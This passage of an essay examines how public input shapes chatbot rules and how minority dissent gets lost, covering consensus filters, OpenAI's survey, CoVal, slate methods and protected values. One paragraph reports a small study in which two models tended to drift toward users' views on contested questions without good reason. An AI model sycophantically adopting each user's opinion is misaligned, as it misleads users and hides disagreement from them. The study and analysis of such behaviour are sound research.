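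### The model trained on the public's rules

The organisers rewrote each remaining statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that…". They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. During training, another model used these principles to choose between pairs of answers.

The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. Paid raters found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a 22-point Elo gap in harmlessness, apparently in favour of Anthropic's rules and only just statistically significant. A gap of that size means the better model wins about 53% of comparisons. They had reported no significant difference in their 2023 announcement.

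The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability, race and religion. CIP called the pilot a success. It showed that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public without making it less capable, but none of the tests directly measured whether the model followed those rules. The organisers also trained both models on the same prompts, which they later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts.

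The political results are more relevant to dissent. On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles on impartiality. If they are right, rules that both opinion groups supported produced a chatbot that was less willing to say what people in either group think. Many participants may have wanted that, but nobody asked them whether a chatbot should answer political survey questions.

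### Protecting a small group from a large one

The main argument for group-aware consensus is that it stops a majority from imposing its rules on everyone else. Suppose one opinion group has 900 members and another has 100, and 95% of the first but only 10% of the second support a rule. Overall support is 86.5%, so the rule would win almost any ordinary vote, but its group-aware score is about 0.10. The small group's opposition counts as much as the large group's would.

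Huang and colleagues add that subgroups are less likely to reject a set of rules later if it reflects their views. The filter also helps with the coercion argument, that organisers owe a justification to people who must live with rules they do not accept. Under the pilot's cut-off, at most about 28% of either group can have not agreed with any rule that was kept, whereas a majority vote could leave almost a whole group opposed.

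But the method protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose that 93 of 100 participants agree with a statement and seven strongly oppose it. If those seven form their own group, the statement scores about 0.11 and fails. If Polis instead divides everyone into two groups of 50 and all seven end up in the same one, the statement scores 0.83 and passes comfortably. Whether the same seven votes can block the statement therefore depends on whether the opponents also differ from everyone else on enough other statements for Polis to group them separately.

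Blair and colleagues, who studied the score mathematically, object to its reliance on a single way of dividing people. They tested the score on data from 2,836 French voters who had said which of 12 candidates they approved of in the 2007 presidential election. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters were spread across the political spectrum. Group-aware consensus ranked him 11th and Arlette Laguiller first, although she had less support and her supporters were more alike.

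They also deleted some votes to test how well the rankings held up. The group-aware ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. When Blair and colleagues simulated how Polis chooses what to show people, the ranking at low vote rates tended to run opposite to the one from complete data. This seems alarming for Collective Constitutional AI, where a typical participant voted on only about 14% of the statements.

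The comparison is not quite fair, however, because 14% of 12 candidates is fewer than two votes per person, while 14% of 275 statements is 38. Blair and colleagues say that they dropped voters with fewer than seven votes before forming groups, as Polis does. In an election with 12 candidates, this would exclude most people once half the votes were missing. Their test shows that the method can break down when people cast few votes, but not that it did in Collective Constitutional AI. Someone could check by deleting random votes from the pilot, regrouping its participants, and seeing how many of the 75 principles survive.

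Their own proposal uses every statement to divide the participants. To score one statement, the software takes each of the others in turn, splits participants by whether they agreed with it, and measures support for the statement being scored in both groups. It then averages the results. One version, which uses the lower of the two support rates from each split, ranked Bayrou first. Averaging over many splits makes it less likely that one questionable grouping decides the outcome. The method still favours statements with broad support, so it would do little for a view that only a minority holds.

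### What happens to the questions people disagree about

A minority can block a rule, but it can't pass one without the majority's support. If a minority needs something to which the majority is indifferent, support might be 95% in the minority and 50% in the majority, and the proposal fails. The principle on disability shows that a proposal serving a minority's needs can pass when most other people sympathise.

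In the abortion example, suppose the 100 participants form two groups of 50. In the first, 42 agree that a chatbot should give its own view, 3 disagree and 5 pass. In the second, 18 agree, 22 disagree and 10 pass. The statement scores 0.30 and fails. If everyone who took a side voted the other way on the opposite statement, it would score 0.03 and also fail. Amina avoids a rule she dislikes, but the chatbot still has to do something when a user asks about abortion.

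In practice, the more general rules determine what the model does. Under the public constitution, the model should be balanced and prefer facts to opinions, so a model trained on it would probably do roughly what Amina wants. Perhaps most participants would be content with that. But they voted for balance in general, and 60 of the 100 wanted the chatbot to give its view on abortion. In this training method, another AI model applies the general rules, so that model decides whether the chatbot should give its view.

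From my reading of the evidence, this is the most serious problem with consensus filters, mainly because nobody has to admit that a decision was made.

 

Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and using its score to set how often it was used in training. A divisive statement would then have had some influence, but a model trained on both the common-good and the individual-liberty statements would have received contradictory instructions. The organisers could also have listed the divisive questions alongside the constitution, with each group's level of support, to show readers where the public disagreed. Readers have to work through the full Polis report and the released data to find this information, because it is not in the 75 principles.

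A list of popular rules makes the public look more united than it is. Huang and colleagues concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave, and suggested that public participation might transcend partisan divides. The filter did not create this finding, since the average score was already 0.64 across all 275 statements. But that average depends on which statements people voted on. It included 13 statements about accuracy and honesty and another 10 about objectivity, each counted separately, which the organisers later merged. Few people want a dishonest chatbot, so their agreement on many statements about honesty is weak evidence that they agree on harder questions.

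Connor calls such results "illusions of consensus". She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial because its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no substantive connection between the statements the software had identified as shared. For him, people reach consensus by talking to one another. Connor argues that Polis's developers treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions but is hidden by political conflict.

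Her evidence from users is thin, since she found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. A high score does show that people who often vote differently approved of the same sentence, but they may have understood it differently. Two participants can both want a "fair and impartial" chatbot while one expects it to give equal time to both sides and the other expects it to say which side is right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest letting participants discuss the rules and see examples of model behaviour.

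CIP has since had a similar experience with a successor project, described in *Community Models*, that lets any group write a constitution in Polis, again using group-aware consensus. A chatbot then drafts an answer, checks it against the group's principles and revises it before replying. CIP found that people readily agree on broad ideas such as being fair or respectful, but have a much harder time saying how a chatbot should act on them.

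Smaller communities produced some specific rules. One group of people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences wanted the chatbot to always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. In a national vote, people who knew nothing about parole might well have passed on that statement, and their passes would have counted against it. A filter may therefore work better among people who share a problem than across a whole country, although a small community can have dissenters too.

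Members of these communities made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP concluded that people can already adjust a personal assistant to their own needs, and that collective rules matter more in places such as schools, hospitals and courts, where an individual cannot choose a different system. But dropping the divisive questions would also cause the most problems in these places. A hospital that uses AI to help decide which patients to treat first needs a rule for doing so, even if no rule wins 85% support in every group.

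## Keeping minority answers in the result

A group-aware filter can block a rule that a minority dislikes, but its output doesn't show what the minority wanted instead. Other methods try to keep minority answers in the final result. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) distinguish majority voting, which eliminates a minority answer, from averaging, which only weakens it. If nine raters give a comment 0 out of 10 for offensiveness and one gives it 10, the majority verdict is "harmless" and the average is 1. A developer can't tell from either result that one rater in ten found the comment as bad as possible. That rater may also know the most about the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher link such practices to moderation models that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts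 as hate speech.

### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

For its collective alignment study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. All had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where the best answer may depend on one's values. For each request, OpenAI generated three answers reflecting different opinions about how to respond, and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

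The participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it indirectly. It gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told the model to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

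The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI admits that the Spec is open to interpretation, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker may therefore have given higher ranks to answers that people like, whatever the Spec says. The average also doesn't show whether disagreement was spread across participants or concentrated in a few. It would be 80% if everyone agreed with the ranker four times in five, or if 80 people in 100 always agreed and 20 never did. In the second case, the Spec would suit a fifth of the participants very badly.

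OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed preferences that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI was looking for preferences that the crowd shared, and an automated method that selects changes for higher overall agreement is unlikely to propose anything for a minority.

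The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The change clarifies that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

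OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale, individually targeted persuasion. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* rule out "individualized or segmented campaign messages" even if a person checks them before they go out. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, this fitted OpenAI's existing intentions, but the company postponed it to do more work on safeguards first.

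The decision on political targeting is easy to defend because participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees a single persuasive letter has no particular reason to think about a campaign sending a million different ones. But OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether those who wanted tailored content would have changed their minds after hearing the objection.

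People who disagreed with the rest of the crowd had even less influence, since their views were unlikely to become proposals. OpenAI acknowledged that such disagreements matter and that sometimes "no single default will satisfy everyone", but left them for future research.

### When all four answers are unacceptable

Before ranking the answers, participants could mark any of them as unacceptable and explain why, so people who disliked all the options could say so. They marked at least one answer as unacceptable in about 27% of the 18,384 assessments that OpenAI released.

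In one of the invented requests, a user wants to design an engineering forum that will discourage women from joining. All four answers help the user do this, and five of the 14 people who assessed them marked all four as unacceptable. One wrote, "None of the models told the user what they were doing is unethical." These five rejected the framing, because they objected to the options themselves.

The participants still had to fill in a ranking. Three of the five tied all four answers, and the other two put them in some order. If an analyst averages each answer's position across the 14 people, the winner recommends a "ruthless" culture with demanding entry tests. The three complete ties do not affect the order. The other two rankings count like any others, although the people who gave them thought the chatbot should not have helped.

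The marks and explanations therefore preserve the objection in the data, but OpenAI's main results are based on the rankings and on criteria that participants rated separately. Reporting the share of people who marked each winning answer as unacceptable would be a simple improvement. Here that share is 36%, which should make a developer hesitate before training a model to imitate the answer.

### Two versions of the same criteria

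*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains the criteria from the same OpenAI study. For each request, participants rated six ready-made descriptions of what an answer might do, from −10 (the chatbot should avoid it) to +10 (the chatbot should do it). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Someone who disliked all four answers to the forum request could therefore ask for something different, such as a refusal with an explanation.

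The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or too subjective to apply, or that did not follow the instructions, such as "+1". They also removed criteria that contradicted themselves, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

It makes sense to delete a criterion that no answer could meet. But if Carla wrote that a chatbot should be candid about abortion without influencing anyone, a model could easily classify this as a contradiction, even though a careful answer could partly meet both demands.

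The dataset has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the remaining criteria, including those that conflict, with an average of 15.4 per request. For CoVal-core, the researchers used a language model, with human review, to merge similar criteria and select up to four that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with one another.

| Request | Conflicting criteria in CoVal-full | Outcome in CoVal-core |
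|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | Present both sides; take a clear side | Keeps "both sides" |
| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women? | State a moral objection; stay neutral and don't scold | Keeps neither |
| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | Avoid religious commentary; include Islamic context | Keeps neither |

In the first example, participants on average wanted the chatbot not to take a side, and CoVal-core reflects that preference. In the other two, each of the conflicting criteria had a positive average rating, and CoVal-core leaves the conflict unresolved. Collective Constitutional AI treated divisive statements in much the same way, but the CoVal researchers published the full list alongside the short one.

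CoVal-core does not always avoid controversy. In another request, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria tell the chatbot not to express personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold that view, but the parent may not, and would then probably regard the affirmation as a personal opinion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

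Even CoVal-full can lose a disagreement when someone turns it into a score. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

The researchers add up the points and divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root helps people who hold unusual views. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each of those criteria has only one rating. If the person who wrote it gives it 10, it is worth 10 points. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is also worth 10 points, which is 5 times the fourth root of 16. Adding up the ratings would instead have given the ready-made criterion 80 points.

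Averaging the ratings causes more trouble because it can hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, its score is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about. The individual ratings in the released data would show the split.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. On the original answers, they matched it on 61% and 58% of pairs, respectively.

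CoVal-core performs about as well with roughly a quarter of the criteria, but this test would hardly register the loss of everything a small minority wanted, because it measures success against the crowd as a whole. The answers on offer made the problem worse. For each request, people compared the crowd's original favourite with two rewritten versions of it, so anyone who had disliked the favourite could choose only that answer or a variation on it.

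A more relevant test would check how well the scores predict the choices of people who were in the minority the first time. For contested requests, Hitzig and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers report results for different subgroups and weightings instead of a single ranking.

### A slate instead of a single winner

An organiser that wants to describe public opinion can publish a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. Choosing the most popular statements is a poor way to build one. In the abortion example, 60 of the 100 participants want the chatbot to give its own view, and the five most popular statements could all be versions of that opinion.

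Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2017) proposed a minimum standard in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Suppose that n people each approve some of the available statements and the organiser will publish k of them. The slate satisfies justified representation if the following always holds:

if at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves a statement on the slate.

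With 100 participants and five statements to select, n/k is 20, so if 20 people share a view, at least one of them must agree with a selected statement. This standard is weak because the other 19 may agree with none of the selected statements. Stricter versions give larger groups more statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* showed that software can meet standards of this kind by carefully choosing which statements to show participants, even if they vote on only a small fraction of them.

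Justified representation protects a group only if it is large enough. The slates below are the shortest on which it would protect each group if everyone in the group approved a statement that expressed their shared view.

| Group in the abortion example | People | Shortest slate |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | 12 | 9 statements |
| Rejection of the framing | 8 | 13 statements |
| Outright opposition | 7 | 15 statements |
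| Trade-off refusal | 5 | 20 statements |

A five-statement slate guarantees nothing to any of these groups alone, but they can gain protection together if they approve the same statement. For example, if all 25 people who pressed disagree approved "A chatbot should keep its views on abortion to itself", the slate would have to include a statement that at least one of them approves. The slate could still leave out both Dev's reason and Edith's.

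Justified representation only helps an organiser choose among existing statements, and participants may not have written the ones that would represent them best. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues used a language model to write new statements.

1. Participants describe their views in a survey.
2. The model writes a statement for some group of n/k participants, aiming for the highest possible rating from the least enthusiastic member of that group.
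3. The model predicts how each participant would rate the statement.
4. The software assigns the statement to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 with the remaining people until it has k statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that this method gives a guarantee to any group of at least n/k people if the model performs its tasks perfectly. If every member of the group would rate their own assigned statement below some level, say 4 out of 5, then there is no other statement, even one nobody has thought of yet, that they would all rate 4 or higher. Real models make mistakes, so the proof does not show how well the method works in practice.

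In the abortion example, the software would probably assign the first three statements to the 60 people in the majority. That leaves two statements for the other 40 people. One might be that chatbots should keep their opinions to themselves. The other would have to represent 20 people who may have little in common except that they disagree with the majority, such as Ben, Carla and some who think like Dev. Their statement might well be vague, but this would not break the guarantee if no 20 of them could agree on a better one.

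Fish and colleagues tried the method on the question of how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. They surveyed 100 Americans and condensed the answers into five statements. They then matched each of another 100 people to one of the statements, and 93 said it represented their view "mostly" or "perfectly". In a later version of the study, on abortion policy, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is high for such a divisive subject, although each person was rating a statement selected to suit them.

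In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allowed for errors by the model and replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. They tested the new version on suggestions for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. A limit on length makes sense for a document people have to read, but small groups are still entitled to only a small part of it.

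A slate is useful for showing which views a public holds, but it does not settle what a developer should do when the statements conflict. For example, a chatbot cannot both give and withhold its opinion on abortion in the same conversation. Someone still has to choose a rule, but readers can use the slate to see which views that rule goes against.

### Group statements that answer their critics

A different approach is to write one statement and revise it in response to the people who dislike it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

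The members of a small group, typically about five people, first write down their opinions privately. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds an election, using these predicted rankings as votes, to pick a winning statement. Members write critiques of the winner. The first model drafts new statements using the original opinions and the critiques, and a second election picks the revised version.

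The first election offers a dissenter little protection, since four similar rankings will usually defeat one, but the critiques give the dissenter another chance to influence the result. Suppose Amina doesn't want the chatbot to give its own view on abortion, and the other four people in her group do. She might object that the first statement ignores users who want to make up their own minds. The revised statement could let the chatbot give its view, but only after it has set out the main arguments and only if the user still wants it.

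Edith would gain much less, because she doesn't want the chatbot to discuss abortion at all. The model could add a sentence acknowledging that some people object to the whole idea, but no wording would make the majority's rule acceptable to her.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK and included a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, and groups were less divided after the process. The mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the system would do better than an experienced professional.

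Tessler and colleagues measured whose views the statements reflected by converting the texts into numbers that represent their meaning and comparing them. The first statements reflected the majority and the minority roughly in proportion to their size. The revised statements gave the minority's critiques more weight than the minority's share of the group. This is better evidence that dissent affects the result than most methods can offer. But similarity of meaning is a crude measure of influence, since a statement can discuss an objection at length and then reject it.

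A successful revision can also hide earlier disagreement. If Amina endorses the revised statement, a reader may think that she never disagreed. Some citizens' assemblies publish minority reports for people who cannot support the conclusion. An organiser using the Habermas Machine could similarly publish the critiques and the level of support next to the final statement.

### Minorities in AI summaries

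Most organisers who use AI on public comments want a simple summary rather than a negotiated statement, usually because there are too many comments to read. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write such summaries. They collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people and had another 4,500 judge summaries of such opinions, including whether the summaries represented their own views. They then trained a small model to predict these judgments and used it to evaluate 18 language models. The summaries persistently under-represented minority positions, and the order of the input comments could also bias them.

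Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to summarise thousands of contributions, but warn that minority views are often under-represented in both the models' training text and the resulting summaries. Pei and Pentland also worked on the 2025 study, so this warning does not independently confirm it. Current models are newer than those in that study and may do better, but an organiser should test this before relying on them.

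Even with a more accurate model, a proportional summary can leave too little room for a minority's reasons. Suppose 30 people in 1,000 oppose a hospital's use of AI, and the organiser wants a 200-word summary. A strictly proportional summary would give them six words, enough to mention their objection but not to explain it. If the 30 include the only patients who have experienced a particular failure, their explanation may be the most useful thing in the consultation. The organiser could set aside a fixed amount of space for objections and report how many people made each one, so that readers don't mistake 30 people for half the public. The organiser could also show the draft to a sample of those who objected and ask whether it describes their view accurately.

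### Several defaults and the rules that everyone shares

All these methods are easier if a developer does not need one answer for everyone. Amina could use a chatbot that sets out the arguments on abortion, while people in the majority use one that gives its view. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, provide some of the best evidence for keeping minority answers. They analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described ideal AI behaviour in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, with some asking for sources, some for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human-like a chatbot should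 be and how strictly developers should limit it.

These percentages do not measure opposition. Participants typically wrote about 40 words, so most of those who left out truthfulness presumably did not want a dishonest chatbot. The distinctions people drew without prompting are more informative. Many separated what a model should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested", which a choice between two answers cannot record. A developer could satisfy many of these people with a sensible default and an easy way to change it.

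Personal settings can go wrong if the chatbot adopts each user's opinions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that such a model can look pluralistic across all its users while each of them hears only agreement. If it tells both opponents and supporters of abortion that they are right, both views appear in its output, but neither group learns why the other disagrees. In a small test, they found that two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions, often without giving a good reason. A setting that controls how a chatbot handles disagreement, such as whether it offers an opinion at all, carries less of this risk than one that controls which opinion it holds.

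The more basic objection is that some rules have to be the same for everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a model as long as they respect certain community rules. A user who wants help targeting voters individually cannot reasonably claim this as a personal preference, because the voters bear the consequences. The same applies to a hospital's rule on which patients to treat first. The public still has to set the bounds somehow, and a minority can lose that decision like any other.

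Whether a personal setting helps a dissenter therefore depends on what the dissenter objects to. If Amina only dislikes hearing a chatbot's opinion, she can solve the problem by switching it off. But her own setting won't help if she worries that chatbots will sway millions of other people, as Edith almost certainly does.

A vote on a single statement cannot distinguish between these two kinds of objection, but the data from OpenAI's study could. Participants ranked each set of answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. On a request asking whether people should stop eating beef, one participant personally preferred an answer that defended beef as part of many cultures, but thought a balanced answer would be best for the world. Developers could use the personal rankings to design options for users, and the rankings for the world to help decide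 which rules no user should be able to switch off.

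## Refusing to trade one value against another

Ranking answers twice, once for oneself and once for the world, doesn't help someone who refuses to weigh the values behind them. Carla, who wants a chatbot to be both candid and restrained about abortion, won't say how much of one she would give up for the other. At least four positions can lead someone to refuse this kind of trade-off.

| Position | What Carla might say | What she could accept |
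|---|---|---|
| One value is absolute | "Nothing justifies a machine swaying people on abortion." | A rule that always puts restraint first |
| The values can't be compared | "I've weighed them. Neither wins, and it isn't a draw." | Either rule, if nobody says it won |
| Comparing them is wrong | "Honesty isn't something you put a rate on." | A decision that doesn't claim to rest on a rate |
| This exchange is unfair | "You could give us both if you spent more on it." | Other options, or someone else bearing the cost |

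### Absolute, incomparable or taboo

Psychologists call an absolute value a protected value. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values come from rules about what a person may do, not just from views about which outcomes are best. People who hold them tend to ignore the amount of harm, get angry at the thought of a trade-off, and deny that anyone needs to make one. They also care about their own part in the harm. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees.

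A person can also refuse without thinking that either value is absolute. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls this the small-improvement argument. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

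Ruth Chang argues instead, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), that "better", "worse" and "equally good" may not be the only ways two things can compare. A fourth may be that they are "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity. John Broome thinks such cases are vague, so it is neither true nor false that one option is better. An organiser doesn't have to settle this debate, because on all of these views a small improvement to one option may not decide the matter. It would make more difference if Donald Regan is right that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, even if nobody can tell which. In that case Carla is merely uncertain, and her refusal is closer to an ordinary "don't know".

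People consider some comparisons wrong to make at all. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) distinguish these from comparisons that are merely hard. A parent who won't put a price on a child thinks that a good parent wouldn't work out the figure, and more information wouldn't change that. Similarly, Raz thinks that people who believe friendship can be compared with money are incapable of having friends, though he doesn't think they are mistaken.

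Chang (2001) replies in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* that this asks too much of friends. Someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar has compared the two, and can surely still be a friend. Believing that the two are comparable doesn't disqualify them the way being willing to sell the friendship for a dollar would. This is a good objection, and it suggests that many refusals are narrower than they sound. Carla can decline to set a rate and still agree that a trace of extra candour isn't worth swaying a million people.

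Raz also noticed that people who reject a direct exchange often accept an indirect one. Many people who would never take money to stop seeing a friend will move to another city for a better-paid job. Carla might also be willing to choose between two complete rulebooks that differ in candour, restraint and a dozen other things. But if an analyst used her choices to calculate how she trades candour for restraint, the organiser would still get the number she had refused to give.

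### When the question causes offence

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested how people judge someone who considers a taboo exchange. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny or on things like equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought, and the researchers used readers' reactions to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

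| Robert's choice | Average outrage, quick decision | Average outrage, long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Deliberating for a long time made readers think better of Robert when he was choosing between two lives and worse of him when he was weighing a life against money, even if he made the choice most of them wanted. Outrage averaged 1.5 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he saved him after much deliberation.

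Organisers usually assume that more time and information will help people answer. These results suggest that they do help when participants see a conflict between two serious values, but may backfire when participants think one side shouldn't count. Carla might be willing to think for an hour about candour and restraint, but feel insulted if the organiser asked how much candour she would give up to lower the company's legal costs.

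An organiser could exploit this by describing a question about costs as a clash of principles. Fiske and Tetlock expect officials to do this sort of thing. They list obscuring the trade-off, passing responsibility to others and delaying as ways to avoid blame, and think openly explaining a taboo trade-off is probably the least effective political strategy. If cost is the real reason for a rule, participants need to know that, even if more of them then refuse to answer.

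An organiser also cannot draw up a neutral list of values that nobody may price. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from political groups about buying and selling various things. Selling votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child drew an average outrage score of 4.5, compared with 2.7 for ordinary purchases such as food or a house. But libertarians were hardly bothered by any of it, while socialists objected even to some of the ordinary purchases.

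Fiske and Tetlock explain such differences with four models that people use to organise their relationships: sharing in common, ranking by authority, matching like for like, and pricing. A trade becomes taboo when someone applies one model where others think a different one belongs, and people usually object most to putting prices on things they share. The voting tokens that Inclusive.AI gave its participants could provoke the same objection, because spreading a limited number of tokens over statements is a kind of pricing. Some people may refuse to do this for questions of conscience but be willing to vote on the same statements one at a time.

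### Do absolute values survive questioning?

Many people who say that a value is absolute will make exceptions when pressed. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on this. In one, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. The students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked to imagine benefits that would justify these actions, they could do so about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

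In a later experiment with a better control, some participants had to look for exceptions to only half of their items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had reconsidered, and went from 46% to 47% on the rest.

Lowering the probability of harm had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve genetically engineered wheat, given different possible benefits and harms. Some said that a particular harm was unacceptable at any probability. Yet in these cases, they approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

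People were also willing to choose between two protected values. In an experiment about cuts to government programmes, participants considered pairs of cuts, both of which they had called unacceptable. In 66% of these cases, they did not think it would be immoral to sacrifice one programme to save the other. In 23%, they said that such choices can always be avoided. That may be true of some cuts, but a government with a fixed budget may still have to choose.

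Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held" and recommend that researchers question people further before accepting a refusal. Further questioning seems reasonable when someone says "never" without having thought of a hard case. But the slogan overstates the evidence that people abandon these values. The researchers told participants that some of their answers might not really be protected values, then asked them to find exceptions. Some people probably changed their answers because the researchers seemed to want them to. Even in the better-controlled experiment, about seven in ten absolute answers remained absolute.

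Changing an answer under questioning doesn't show that the first answer was insincere. Baron and Leshner themselves say that someone can break a value they hold and feel guilty about it, which is a sign that the value is real. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, provide some evidence that these values can be firm. They described the same environmental outcomes in positive or negative terms, and the wording clearly affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones.

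A person can also admit an exception without accepting a fixed rate of exchange between two values. Suppose Carla admits that a chatbot should set restraint aside if a candid answer would save someone's life. The organiser has learned that restraint isn't absolute for her and that at least one benefit outweighs it. The organiser has learned almost nothing about her view of an ordinary question on abortion, where she may still find that neither value outweighs the other. Further questions can narrow the range of cases in which she refuses, but they need not narrow it to a single point.

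### What a forced answer does to the data

An example shows what goes wrong when software cannot record Carla's refusal. Suppose the organiser scores three chatbot answers from 0 to 10 on each value.

| Answer | Candour | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 2 |
| Franker | 9 | 2 |
| Reserved | 2 | 8 |

Carla prefers Franker to Frank because it is more candid and no less restrained. She declines to choose between Reserved and either of the other two.

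A complete ranking has to put one option in each pair ahead or record a tie. Carla rejects putting either Frank or Reserved ahead, but a tie would misreport her view too. If Frank and Reserved were exactly as good as each other, and Franker is better than Frank, then Franker would also have to be better than Reserved, which Carla denies.

This problem doesn't arise for everyone who refuses. A person for whom restraint is absolute can rank all three answers by restraint, using candour only to break ties. That ranking is complete, but it has no finite exchange rate, because no gain in candour makes up for any loss of restraint.

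Developers often train chatbots on choices between two answers using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score and assumes that

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. In this example, let an answer's score be *a* times its candour plus *b* times its restraint.

Now the organiser removes the option to decline. Carla chooses Franker over Frank nine times in ten, and picks Frank by mistake the other time. She tosses a coin to choose between Frank and Reserved.

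1. Franker has one more point of candour than Frank. A 90% chance requires a score gap of about 2.2, so *a* is 2.2.
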